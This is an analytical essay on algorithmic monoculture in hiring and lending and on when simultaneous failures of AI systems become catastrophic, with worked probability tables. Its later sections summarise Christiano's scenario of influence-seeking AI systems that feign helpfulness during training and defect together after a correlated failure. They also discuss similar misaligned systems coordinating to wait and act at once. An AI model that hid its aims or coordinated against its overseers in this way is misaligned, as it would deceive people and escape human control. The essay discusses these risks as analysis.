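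Ajunwa also describes people who never get a score. A 53-year-old man finds that the application form's menu of graduation dates goes back only to 2000. A mother who can work only during school hours gets an error message whenever she enters them. Both give up, and the system may keep no record that they tried. Ajunwa writes that these examples reflect the experiences of real applicants. An auditor who measured homogenization from completed applications would miss both people, even if every employer in town used the same form.

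Creel has since developed the exclusion complaint in an unpublished manuscript, which Hedden and Raghavan describe. She draws on contractualism, T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, in which the test of an arrangement is whether the people it affects could reasonably reject it. She considers résumé screening, where software removes most applications and recruiters read the rest. If every firm uses the same software, the same people never reach a human reader. In Creel's view, they can reasonably reject this system if there is a feasible, low-cost alternative that reduces the exclusion without merely shifting it onto other people. She proposes that individual firms add some randomness to their screening.

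In this argument, people miss out on the good of human consideration, which is not the same as a job. The argument fails if every alternative shuts out somebody else instead.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2024), which Creel co-wrote, takes a broader view. It builds on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow place that people must get through to reach many of the good things in life. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and if it is strict, as when nobody who fails a test can get in by another route. It is legitimate to the extent that it is well justified.

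Jain and colleagues' main illustration is an imaginary society, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which warriors get all the wealth and respect. At sixteen, everyone takes a test that decides who becomes a warrior, and the children of warriors usually win because they have had better food and training. Suppose the society makes the contest fair by raising all children in the same academies. A child who would have made an excellent scribe still can't gain wealth or respect except by becoming a warrior. Following Fishkin, Jain and colleagues object that equal access to a single opportunity gives people little freedom to shape their lives.

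Fishkin, like Jain and colleagues, therefore puts severity ahead of legitimacy. On their view, a well-justified requirement that blocks nearly every path deserves more attention than a badly justified one that blocks few. Their complaint does not depend on Creel and Hellman's discussion of arbitrariness, because an accurate test can still be a severe bottleneck.

Jain and colleagues then argue that only one kind of pluralism is necessary, which is that many kinds of people get repeated chances at things they value. Different vendors, models and criteria are useful only as means to that. In a rich society, a single algorithm with a single criterion could control access to everything and still meet this requirement if it admitted 99% of people to a good life and excluded a different 1% each year. For any two opportunities in that society, the homogenization ratio would be 100, the highest possible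 with a 1% rejection rate. A very high ratio is therefore compatible with what they want, provided that few people lose out and nobody loses out for long.

### When the number of jobs is fixed

Hedden and Raghavan reply that changing the algorithm does not change the number of jobs. They consider a market in which algorithms do all the hiring, and each firm in turn takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A candidate whom one firm passes over can still get the next job, even if both firms use the same list, because the first firm hires the top-ranked candidate and the second hires the runner-up.

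Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person, with Firm 1 choosing first. Under monoculture, both firms use the same ranking. There are six possible rankings, and C is left without a job in the two that rank C last. Under polyculture, each firm has its own ranking, which makes 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs. This table shows how many of those pairs leave C without a job.

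| Firm 1 hires | Firm 1's possible rankings | Firm 2's rankings that pass over C | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ABC, ACB | ABC, BAC, BCA | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| B | BAC, BCA | ABC, ACB, BAC | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| C | CAB, CBA | None, since C already has a job | 0 |

C misses out in 12 of the 36 pairs, or one third, exactly as under monoculture. Two of the three candidates always get jobs, so if every ranking is equally likely, each candidate has a one-third chance of being left out. The example shows that monoculture does not by itself raise the risk of exclusion. It does not apply to a particular algorithm known to rank C low.

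Hedden and Raghavan cite a model of matching markets by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg that supports the same point on a larger scale. The model has many firms and more candidates than jobs. Each firm makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and candidates accept the offer they like best. The cutoff settles at the level that fills every job. If firms score candidates independently, each candidate has more chances to score well somewhere, so firms must set a higher cutoff to avoid hiring too many people. As many candidates therefore end up without a job as when all firms score them the same way.

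To see how this affects the homogenization ratio, suppose that 1,000 people apply to two employers with 300 jobs each and are equally likely to prefer either one.

| | Same algorithm | Independent algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Offers from each employer | 600 | About 368 |
| Rejection rate at each employer | 40% | About 63% |
| People with no offer | 400 | 400 |
| Homogenization ratio | 2.5 | 1 |

When the employers switch to independent algorithms, the ratio falls from 2.5 to 1, but no more people get jobs. In the earlier example of two lenders, 400 people were refused by both when the lenders were identical and only 160 when they were independent, because each lender's rejection rate stayed at 40%. Hedden and Raghavan point out that this kind of comparison implicitly adds places. If each employer kept its old cutoff after the switch, 840 people would get offers for 600 jobs.

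Who is left out does change, and this can matter. In Peng and Garg's model, as the number of independent firms grows, the probability that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 1, because a good candidate whom one firm underrates will probably impress another. With a single imperfect algorithm, one unlucky score can keep a good candidate out everywhere. The result holds only if very large scoring errors are rare. If they are common enough, independent firms hire more or less at random. The result also assumes that firms make independent mistakes, which Hedden and Raghavan think is implausible because human recruiters share prejudices about accents and looks, and algorithms share training data.

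Monoculture benefits the people it favours, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take the job they like best. Under polyculture, a successful candidate may have to settle for an employer they like less.

These models assume that firms fill all their jobs. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that firms with the same list might compete for the same few candidates and leave some jobs unfilled, so monoculture could reduce the number of people hired. They also note that real firms advertise at different times and that nobody applies to all of them. They call for studies of markets that have moved towards or away from monoculture. Without that evidence, the claim that polyculture leaves fewer people jobless has little support, and the claim that the numbers are equal is only a good first approximation.

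Jain and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They criticize what they call zero-sum thinking, the assumption that helping one child win a place in the warrior contest means another child loses one. They argue that a society should add more routes to a good life instead of arguing about who wins a single contest. This is sensible advice for a society, but it is hard to apply to hiring software. They concede in a footnote that the choice of algorithms rarely determines which roles a society has or how well it rewards them.

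### Could monoculture shut out a whole group?

Even if total losses stay the same, monoculture would be worse if it concentrated them on one race or sex. Imagine 100 candidates, 90 firms with one job each, and a social group with ten members. Under monoculture, the whole group goes without work only if the shared algorithm ranks all ten at the bottom. Under polyculture, the whole group can go without work even if some of the 90 algorithms don't rank all ten at the bottom. It would be far less likely for all 90 to do so.

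Hedden and Raghavan show this is a mistake. Under polyculture, a candidate can miss out in many ways besides coming last on every list. Even one who comes second on all 90 lists gets nothing if the 90 firms have 90 different favourites. If nothing is known about the algorithms, so that every ranking is equally likely, any particular group of ten has the same chance of all being rejected under either system, about one in 17 trillion.

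More information about the algorithms can favor either monoculture or polyculture. If every available algorithm puts some group at the very bottom, monoculture is certain to exclude a group, while polyculture might not. If no algorithm has this bias, monoculture is certain not to exclude an entire group, while polyculture could do so by accident. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think any of these assumptions is more realistic than the others.

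All of these cases concern the exclusion of every member of a group, which regulators rarely find. The racial disparities in the pymetrics records, for example, were gaps in recommendation rates. The argument about total exclusion does not settle whether monoculture makes such partial disparities larger or more widespread. Hedden and Raghavan make one practical point in monoculture's favour, that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when the results come from one algorithm instead of the interaction of many.

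### Does a weaker candidate deserve a chance?

The complaint about chances does not depend on the number of jobs. The woman could accept that somebody had to go without a job and still object that a shared algorithm with fixed inputs guaranteed it would be her.

The philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness offers the best support for this. He holds that people can have claims to a good, for instance because they need or merit it, and that fairness means satisfying those claims in proportion to their strength. Nobody can divide a job, so a lottery gives each person a chance instead of a share. The lottery should be weighted by the strength of each claim, so an applicant with a claim of strength 51 would have a 51% chance against a rival with a claim of 49. Giving the first applicant the job for certain would let a tiny difference in merit decide the whole outcome.

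This kind of fairness is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes Broome's view that fairness is perfectly achieved if all the candidates get the same amount, even if they all get nothing. An employer who cancelled the vacancy would therefore treat equally qualified applicants with perfect fairness. The theory can support the woman's objection that others had a chance and she had none, but not an objection that too few people have jobs.

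The philosophers James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood disputed the theory, arguing that it is almost impossible to work out the correct weights. Sharadin replied that this objection leaves Broome's account of what fairness requires intact. Both sides could be right in a sense, since an employer might owe applicants weighted chances without being able to calculate them. In that case, the duty would be of limited use to a regulator.

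Hedden and Raghavan give three answers to the argument from chances. First, they deny that monoculture removes chance and that polyculture supplies it. A shared algorithm can include randomness, and firms often change or experiment with their algorithms. A polyculture of fixed algorithms has no randomness of its own, though the order in which firms hire can add some. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates ABC and Firm 2 ranks them ACB, B is left without a job if Firm 1 chooses first, and C is if Firm 2 does.

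Hedden and Raghavan also question whether people with weaker claims are owed a chance. Broome finds it implausible that someone whose claim is only slightly weaker than the others' should have no chance, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that he gives no argument for this. Perhaps fairness requires giving the job to the person with the strongest claim.

In their last answer, they accept Broome's theory for the sake of argument. Suppose fairness requires giving two candidates chances of 90% and 10%. Monoculture might give them 100% and 0%, while polyculture gives them 50% each. Both fall short, but monoculture comes closer. So a system that gives everyone some chance is not automatically fairer than one that doesn't.

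The answer works well when one candidate is clearly better, but badly for near ties. If the fair chances are 51% and 49%, an even lottery is almost exactly right, and certainty for one candidate is about as wrong as it could be. Near ties are probably common in mass hiring, where thousands of people may apply for one position. In the pymetrics study, Bommasani and colleagues counted any score below 0.5 as a rejection and any score above it as a recommendation. Applicants scoring 0.49 and 0.51 got opposite answers from that model, and each would get the same answer again every time they applied with the same results. Neither Broome nor the hiring researchers make this objection, which is an inference from Broome's theory and the hiring data. It gives the woman a reasonable complaint only if her scores were close to the cutoff.

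### The same people, year after year

Suppose 100 people compete for 90 jobs every year for a decade. If the same ten people miss out each time, they are unemployed for the whole decade. If a different ten miss out each year, everyone is unemployed for one year. The unemployment rate is 10% in both cases, but the harm is much greater in the first if savings run out and skills fade.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that such inequality could matter, but doubt that monoculture makes it worse. A good algorithm should respond to recent performance and new qualifications. When a shared algorithm puts a different person last, a different person goes without a job. Under polyculture, the same person can miss out even when the rankings change. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates ABC and Firm 2 ranks them CBA. The firms hire A and C, and B misses out. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year,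 Firm 1 hires C, Firm 2 hires A, and B misses out again.

They also argue that polyculture might keep rejecting the same people more reliably than a single error-prone algorithm would. One advantage of polyculture is that many independent judgements, taken together, are more accurate than one. But accurate judgements tend to be stable, because people's abilities don't change much from year to year.

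The examples prove that polyculture doesn't guarantee turnover. How much turnover monoculture allows depends on how often its inputs change. The pymetrics system resembles the monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan set aside as a caricature, one that judges people only on fixed characteristics. It reuses an applicant's stored results, and its games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks, which a new qualification is unlikely to change. For most of a year, at least, she can do little to change her inputs. This reply to Hedden and Raghavan relies on the facts of one system, and nobody has yet tested whether its stable inputs lead to longer unemployment. The pymetrics records can't be used to test this, because they contain recommendations, not hires, and most of the applicants appear only once.

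Polyculture gives rejected applicants a reason to apply elsewhere. In Peng and Garg's model, sending more applications improves a candidate's match under polyculture but not under monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan observe that this mostly helps people with the time and money to keep applying, who tend to be better off already. Unemployed people can be an exception, since they may have more time and a stronger motive to apply.

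### Where the fixed-jobs reply runs out

The reply is weakest when the good in question is not a job. Creel's complaint was about human consideration, and the number of people who get it isn't fixed. Suppose that 100 people apply to ten employers, each of which interviews ten people and hires one, so that ten people get jobs however the employers choose. If the employers share an algorithm, they all interview the same ten people, and the other 90 get no interview. If they choose independently, only about 35 people get no interview.

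How much this matters depends on what an interview is worth to someone who doesn't get the job. Hedden and Raghavan think it is often worth little, especially to applicants who never learn that a recruiter read their file. They argue that an applicant who fails the screening may still have had a chance at the job, just as a sports team that misses the playoffs had a chance at the championship when the season began. They concede that an interview can bring practice and confidence, and that there may be reason to spread consideration more evenly if it is good in itself.

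They then set screening aside and study fully automated hiring, reasoning that if the most extreme monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. The interview example suggests a gap in that reasoning. One person can have ten interviews but only one job, so a result about jobs does not carry over to interviews. This is an inference from their own distinction between exclusive and non-exclusive goods. It supports a modest version of Creel's complaint, since a system that leaves 90 people without an interview needs some defence when the same number of interviews could have reached 65 people.

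Another difficulty is that a shared ranking may use irrelevant criteria. Hedden and Raghavan answer Broome partly by saying that better-qualified candidates have stronger claims, but that defends a shared ranking only to the extent that the ranking tracks qualifications. They themselves mention Kyle Behm, whose story Cathy O'Neil told in *Weapons of Math Destruction*. Behm was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down for a mental health condition. It would be little comfort to him that somebody else got each job. Jain and colleagues give a less dramatic example, in which every company's software rejects people with gaps in their employment, including those who stopped work to care for a child or recover from an illness. No single company would notice that all the others were rejecting these applicants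 too.

Creel and Hellman have already made the central point that an arbitrary tool provides no justification for the harm it does. Combining their argument with Hedden and Raghavan's implies that irrelevant criteria also undercut the reply about merit. This also applies to polyculture, where different firms may use different foolish criteria, but there a person would have to be unlucky many times to lose every job for bad reasons.

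The clearest exceptions are decisions that don't hand out a limited number of places. Hedden and Raghavan discuss film awards, where every show can choose the same best actor. A shared ranking would therefore leave more actors without a prize, although shows might choose different winners to keep their audiences. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future research. The following cases extend their reasoning and don't come from published replies to them.

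Consider five banks that screen a million honest customers for fraud, each wrongly flagging 1% of them. If the banks use the same software, 10,000 people cannot open an account at any of them. With independent software, about 49,000 people are rejected by at least one bank, but almost certainly nobody is rejected by all five. Polyculture therefore prevents the total exclusion of 10,000 people, which is pure loss because wrongly rejecting one customer does not free a place for another.

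It does so by spreading the errors over more people. The five banks make 50,000 false accusations in both cases. If a single flag is a minor nuisance and the customer can go to another bank, spreading the errors is much better. But if the banks share their flags, so that one accusation leads all five to refuse the customer, independent software would shut out 49,000 people instead of 10,000. The benefit of polyculture therefore depends on whether a person needs only one favourable decision or needs all of them to be favourable.

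Medical diagnosis often resembles the first case. If one system misses a patient's disease, the patient can benefit when another finds it, and no other patient has to go undiagnosed as a result. Benefits are usually an entitlement, so wrongly refusing one applicant doesn't help anyone else who qualifies. But an applicant may have only one agency to apply to, and then the useful second judgement is an appeal to someone who doesn't rely on the same software. If the budget is capped, as with a housing waiting list, the number of places is fixed again.

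Lending falls in between. Hedden and Raghavan treat the supply of credit as roughly fixed. That seems reasonable for a lender with a set sum to lend this year, but less so for one that can raise more money whenever it finds more good borrowers.

### Four questions, in order

A first question in judging a particular case can be whether the number of places is fixed. If it isn't, each person wrongly rejected by every system is an additional victim, and reducing the number of such people is a clear gain, unless a single bad decision does all the damage. If the number of places is fixed, the complaint has to be about who misses out, for how long, or some other good, such as an interview.

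The next consideration is whether the criterion is relevant to the job. If it isn't, the excluded person has no reason to accept the result. A relevant criterion gives the employer a justification, though, as Creel and Hellman argue, that justification may be too weak to support excluding someone from nearly everything.

The judge then needs to know whether the exclusion persists. Jain and colleagues describe a society with one algorithm, which is tolerable largely because a different 1% loses out each year. An applicant who can try again next month with new information is much better off than one who keeps the same score for years.

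The last question is whether there is an alternative that would be easy to adopt. Creel's proviso applies here, because an alternative that only moves the same loss to someone else with an equal claim does not resolve the complaint. An alternative that spreads interviews more widely, removes an irrelevant criterion or lets people replace old information might resolve it.

The woman with ten rejections has a serious case for a second assessment, but there is not yet proof that anyone has wronged her. The number of jobs is roughly fixed, so she can't show that a different system would have left fewer people out of work, and nobody has measured whether the games predicted her performance. Still, her exclusion could last 330 days, and perhaps longer if she got similar results on replaying the games. Letting applicants replay them sooner looks like an easy improvement, though pymetrics might worry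 that people would practise until they passed.

These questions don't cover whether the systems fail at the same time. The woman's ten rejections could arrive months apart, from ten models that are all working as their designers intended. The vendor's faulty update stops all ten employers at once, but it would raise little concern under this test because it singles nobody out and is over by evening.

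## Defining the simultaneous failure that would be catastrophic

Losing a day of hiring to the vendor's faulty update would be a nuisance. The same fault would be far more serious if hospitals used the software to assign nurses to wards, or if the vendor needed three months to repair it. To tell a nuisance from a catastrophe, an analyst has to know which systems fail, over what period, from what common cause, with what loss, and how fast they recover.

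What counts as "the same period" depends on how long repairs take, so repair time is a sensible measure of it. Suppose two vendors each break down once, one in January and the other in March. If each repair takes a day, employers can always turn to the vendor that is working. If each repair takes three months, neither vendor works for part of March.

A cause can also end long before its effects do. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that brought down millions of Windows machines. People then had to fix each machine by hand, according to *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. (The paper dates the outage to 2025.) The outage cost about $5.4 billion, according to Wealth Professional's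 *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*.

### What the idea of structural risk leaves open

Zwetsloot and Dafoe developed the idea of structural risk mainly out of an interest in causes. Investigators who look for misuse or accidents tend to stop at the last person or machine in the causal chain. They suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. A risk is structural in their sense if changing one agent's behaviour would do little to change the risk.

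One historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Because their timetables interlocked, governments had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent view, this helped turn mostly defensive decisions into a general war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them.

The ten employers who share a vendor fit this description, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't discuss shared software or correlated failure. Their gravest example is the fear that AI could help states find each other's hidden missiles and submarines. A state that doubted its ability to retaliate might then strike first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems, let alone failing ones. They say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

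A structural risk can therefore be catastrophic without simultaneous failure, and even when it does involve simultaneous failure, the harm can be trivial. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later commentary on the essay, also warns that the category has vague boundaries if it is defined as risks in which structural causes are especially important. The idea helps analysts look for causes, but they still have to specify what would fail and what people would lose.

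### Four ways to fail together

The simplest kind of simultaneous failure is a shared outage, in which many organizations lose a service because they depend on the same supplier. Everyone notices at once, and the loss depends mostly on how long the outage lasts and whether customers can go elsewhere. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, used similar tests in a case study of the AI supply chain. It considered how critical an outside provider's service is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a customer could find a substitute (FSB, 2025). Hiring software may be concentrated and hard to replace, but for a day or two it is not very critical.

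In a shared wrong judgement, the systems keep running but give answers that are wrong in the same way. Cecchetti and colleagues warn that one flawed model or corrupt data update could cause this failure at many financial institutions. Traditional stress tests are poorly suited to finding it because they trace what banks owe one another, and two banks with no dealings between them can still make the same mistake. Models are likely to share mistakes about rare, extreme losses because they learn from past data, which contains few examples.

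Nothing alerts anyone to a shared wrong judgement, so the losses can grow for years. Discovery may then make matters worse. Cecchetti and colleagues note that investors could rush to sell when they learn of an extreme loss, which may be before it occurs. A vendor can restore the old version of a program in an afternoon, but a bank that corrects its model still holds the bad loans it made.

A feedback loop is different again, because each system may respond sensibly to its inputs, and the damage comes from many systems responding alike. Suppose ten funds hold the same share, and each fund that sells lowers the price by another 1% of its original level. If all ten use models that sell once the price has fallen 5%, a fall of 5% becomes a fall of 15%. If their selling points are two percentage points apart, at 5%, 7%, 9% and so on, the first sale takes the fall to 6% and the selling stops. But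 if the selling points are only one point apart, each sale triggers the next, and the price still falls 15% even though all ten models are different.

Cecchetti and colleagues fear that AI will suggest similar trades to many investors and shorten the time anyone has to intervene. Debt would magnify the effect, since investors who have borrowed heavily must sell when prices drop. Cecchetti and colleagues also report that flash crashes, the sudden falls that high-speed trading can trigger, have so far done limited damage. Prices soon recovered, and only a few institutions suffered.

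The last kind requires systems that share a hidden disposition, which appears only when circumstances change. *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives an influential account of how this could happen. Developers train AI by searching through a huge number of possible behaviours and keeping those that score well. Some of the systems they keep might seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain influence, and it would stay helpful for as long as that served its goal. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would do so by default.

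In his story, people hand over more and more work to AI. Now and then a system fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs. People deal with each case as it comes, and if they do this well enough, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would show them the scale of the problem. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover from a "correlated automation failure". From then on, AI systems that seek influence have more to gain from what follows a catastrophe than from continued good behaviour.

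Christiano expects the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. In his scenario, a few AI systems fail and turn a local shock into a larger one. The larger shock exposes more systems to conditions unlike those in their training, so they fail too, and frightened people make mistakes.

Part of this failure is a feedback loop among brittle machines, which could happen even if none of them had hidden aims. Hidden aims would give many systems a reason to stop cooperating at the same moment, even if they came from different vendors. Christiano thinks the danger exists whether the reasoning happens inside one computer or across a messy economy of interacting systems, so buying from a second vendor would help only if its systems had not acquired the same tendency. For Christiano, the main difference from an ordinary accident is that people would afterwards share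 the world with capable, influence-seeking systems that they probably could not get rid of.

### How alike would advanced systems be?

Some AI safety researchers expect a "homogeneous takeoff", meaning that the systems in use as AI becomes very powerful will be much alike. Training a leading model costs so much more than running one that most organizations will use copies of existing models. Rivals who train their own have reason to imitate a method that has worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers may also use each generation of AI to help build the next, which could pass on its faults.

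If these researchers are right, either nearly all the systems will be aligned, meaning they try to do what people want, or nearly all will be misaligned. Misaligned systems that resembled one another might also coordinate easily. They could wait for the best moment and act together, so no early defection would alert anyone. The alignment of the first such system would then matter enormously, since most later ones would resemble it.

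Critics reply that calling systems "homogeneous" is uninformative without specifying in what respect they are alike. Systems can share an algorithm but be adapted to particular tasks with different data, which may affect their goals. Two misaligned systems might therefore have different goals. Similarity also doesn't guarantee cooperation, since people are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate. There could also be plenty of warning, because a system may try to deceive people before it can do so well.

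The critics' point applies to hiring software too. A homogenization score measures only one kind of similarity, in how systems decide about ordinary applicants under normal conditions. The systems in Christiano's story look as harmless as possible under those conditions. Two of them could make quite different decisions about job applicants and still act against people in response to the same trigger.

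### Who predicts a catastrophe, and who predicts disruption

Official definitions of systemic risk set a much lower bar than Christiano does. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares several. The EU regulation on the ESRB defines it as the risk of a disruption in the financial system that could have serious consequences for the EU's internal market and the wider economy. The collapse of one very large bank might qualify. Kaufman and Scott's much-cited definition is the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than some of its parts.

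The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in a different sense, for risks tied to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Hacker and colleagues object that regulators could overlook smaller systems that critical infrastructure depends on, and could include large models that society hardly relies on. A specialized screening model like those from pymetrics would fall outside the definition no matter how many employers used it.

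Hacker and colleagues instead propose four criteria: how large and widespread the harm is, whether it exceeds the sum of individual losses, whether it might be irreversible, and whether the system is complex enough for harm to spread in ways that are hard to predict. The faulty update does poorly on all four.

Financial authorities mostly predict serious disruption. Cecchetti and colleagues discuss runs, fire sales and crises, and conclude that regulators' existing tools are broadly sufficient if refined. They list loss of human control over AI separately, as a "potential" feature that may never appear. In a letter to the G20 finance ministers published in August, FSB chair Andrew Bailey identified cyber risk as the most immediate AI concern (FSB 2026). He called for strong response and recovery at financial firms and for resilience among their common service providers. A bank could suffer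 an AI-assisted attack without using any AI itself, so a measure of how similarly banks' own models behave might miss this danger entirely.

Christiano makes a far larger claim, that people could permanently lose control of their future. The researchers who expect a homogeneous takeoff also have outcomes of that size in mind. Zwetsloot and Dafoe consider nuclear war, though not as the result of many AI systems failing together. Evidence that a bad update could shut several banks for a week would support the financial authorities but do little to support Christiano.

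None of the official definitions above specifies how many systems must fail. A workable test, which borrows from Hacker and colleagues' criteria and Christiano's point of no recovery, has two conditions. So many systems must fail before anyone can repair them that the remaining systems cannot do the essential work, and the resulting loss must be enormous or permanent. The CrowdStrike outage was costly but would not meet this test. The test also excludes disasters that a single failure could cause, which complicate the case for diversity.

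### When survivors help and when one failure is enough

Suppose ten systems each fail 1% of the time. If they are identical, they all fail together. If they are independent, the chance of a disaster depends on how many must fail at once to cause one.

| Failures needed for a disaster | Chance with ten independent systems | Chance with ten identical systems |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 9.6% | 1% |
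| At least two | 0.43% | 1% |
| At least three | 0.011% | 1% |
| All ten | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1% |

The average number of failed systems is the same in both columns, 0.1. Independence makes it nearly ten times as likely that at least one system fails, but almost impossible that they all do. Whether independence is safer depends on the failure rate and on how many failures it takes to cause a disaster. If each system failed 5% of the time, two or more independent systems would fail together 8.6% of the time, compared with 5% for identical ones, so diversity would reduce the risk of disaster only if a disaster took at least three failures.

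One failure is enough to expose confidential records. If ten contractors hold copies of the same file, a leak at any of them exposes it, and ten different security systems give a thief ten chances to get it. The trust attacks discussed at Birman and Schneider's workshop are similar because they spread from one compromised machine.

Developers often stack several safety checks on an AI system so that one can catch what another misses, an approach known as defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) stress that its success depends on how correlated the checks' failures are. If three checks each miss 10% of dangerous outputs and their misses are independent, one dangerous output in a thousand gets through. If all three miss the same outputs, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single check.

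Many services fall in between, because the remaining providers can take on some extra work when others fail. Imagine ten payment companies that each handle a tenth of a country's payments and could each handle a quarter more. Eight could handle all the payments, so the country can cope with two failures, but a third would overload the remaining seven. The third row of the table shows this case, where independence cuts the risk from 1% to about one in 9,000. The benefit disappears if shops can't switch to another company in time, and Cecchetti and colleagues expect that changing AI providers in an emergency would be expensive.

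The same reasoning applies to misaligned AI. Christiano contrasts his story with the stereotyped one, in which a single powerful system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over humanity. If one system could do that, ten developers using ten different methods would give the world ten chances of disaster. But variety would protect the world if well-behaved systems could contain one rogue system. People may disagree about whether AI developers should all follow the same methods because they disagree about which of these is true.

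### The same trade-off in banking

Economists have studied a similar problem in banking, though their use of "diversification" can be confusing. A bank diversifies by holding many different assets. When every bank does this, they all hold much the same mixture, so diversification within banks reduces diversity between them.

Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, showed that diversification lowers each bank's own chance of failure but makes systemic crises more likely. For example, suppose two banks can either specialize, with one lending to farmers and the other to builders, or each hold half of both kinds of loan. Each kind of loan is equally likely to pay back anything from 0 to 100, independently of the other, and a bank fails if it gets back less than 10.

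| | Specialized banks | Mixed banks |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | 10% | 2% |
| At least one bank fails | 19% | 2% |
| Both banks fail | 1% | 2% |

Mixing protects each bank, because a better year for builders usually offsets a poor one for farmers. But some results that would make only one specialized bank fail make both mixed banks fail. If farm loans return 4 and building loans return 14, the farm bank fails and the builders' bank survives, whereas two mixed banks would each get 9 and both fail.

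Which arrangement is better depends on how much a joint failure costs. Suppose each failed bank costs society one unit, and a double failure costs extra because nobody is left to lend. Mixing is better until the extra cost passes 16 units. Wagner shows more generally that once systemic crises carry additional costs, full diversification is no longer best, and the best amount may be very small.

Nicholas Beale and colleagues looked at this from the regulator's side in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. If the regulator puts extra weight on avoiding several failures at once, the assets each bank would like to hold are not the ones that best protect the system.

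The size of the shocks also matters. Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, found that diversification becomes harmful when only about 2% of shocks come from a fat-tailed distribution, in which enormous shocks are rare but likely enough to matter. Banks that share their losses can absorb many small ones, but a very large loss may overwhelm them all.

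An employer who moves to the most reliable vendor on the market is like the mixed bank. Its own software breaks down less often, but when it does, everyone else's does too. That seems a worthwhile trade for hiring, because if ten employers each lose a day, the total loss is about ten times one employer's loss, and losing the same day adds little to it. But a country whose payment companies all fail on the same day is much worse off than one whose payment companies fail on different days.

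### From a rejected applicant to a crisis

Even if some shared failures could be catastrophic, ordinary rejections seem unlikely to lead to one, since employers still fill their vacancies. If every employer in a country wrongly rejected the same 4% of applicants, it would be a grave injustice to them, but offices, banks and power stations would keep operating.

Hacker and colleagues argue that when a leading model is biased, its errors spread through hiring, lending and content moderation together, and at that scale could threaten the integrity of whole institutions. People who meet the same refusal everywhere may well stop trusting the institutions that refuse them. But this loss of trust would be gradual, without many systems failing at once, and a society could notice it and respond.

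Lending provides a better answer. Cecchetti and colleagues compare reliance on a few pre-trained AI models to reliance on a few credit-scoring models, and the comparison extends easily to a crisis. If five lenders use the same model and it overrates borrowers in a booming industry, all five will lend to the same risky borrowers. When the industry slumps, those borrowers will default on all five lenders at once. A homogenization ratio based on refusals might show nothing unusual, because the dangerous mistakes are approvals.

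At the next stage, the five lenders' models downgrade every firm that resembles the ones that defaulted, including sound firms that only need to renew a loan. A firm that one lender refuses can usually go to another, but not if all five refuse it in the same week. Some sound firms fail for lack of credit, the models treat their failure as further evidence of risk, and the lenders cut back again. Systemic rejection is then part of the feedback loop. It is dangerous because of its timing and the borrowers' need for money, and a ratio calculated over several years of ordinary applications would show neither.

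No such path is apparent in hiring. At most, repeated rejections may point an auditor to a shared component, such as a vendor's stored game results, that could fail in some other way. Even then, the auditor would learn more about an outage from the vendor's client list and a test of how quickly it can restore its service than from the woman's ten rejections.

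## Calculating what a homogenization score reveals about simultaneous failure

Suppose an auditor has a complete record of ten employers' screening software, arranged by person, system and day, that shows whether the software failed each applicant. The auditor can measure homogenization by comparing the systems that judged the same person, and simultaneous failure by comparing the systems that were running on the same day. The published studies of homogenization don't arrange their data this way. The comparison here, including both worked examples, is an original analysis with invented numbers.

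### Persons, systems and days

Let F(i, j, t) be 1 if system j fails person i on day t, and 0 otherwise. The formula that Bommasani and colleagues published in 2022 averages over people and does not include t, so ten rejections in one morning count the same as ten rejections over a year.

Simultaneous failure needs another definition, because a system can fail one person without breaking down. Let D(j, t) be 1 if system j stops on day t or if the share of people it fails that day exceeds some limit, and 0 otherwise. The number of systems that break down on day t is N(t) = D(1, t) + D(2, t) + … + D(10, t). The danger of simultaneous failure depends on how often N(t) is large.

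Two records can have the same homogenization ratio but very different worst days. In the records below, 100 people a day apply to the same two employers for 100 days.

| | Steady record | Record with one bad day |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rejected by the first system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected by the second system | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rejected by both | 200 | 200 |
| Homogenization ratio | 2 | 2 |
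| Most people rejected by both in one day | 2 | 100 |

In the steady record, both systems reject the same two people each day. In the other record, both systems reject all 100 applicants on a single day, and the other 100 double rejections fall on the remaining 99 days. An auditor who pools the days gets a ratio of 2 from each record.

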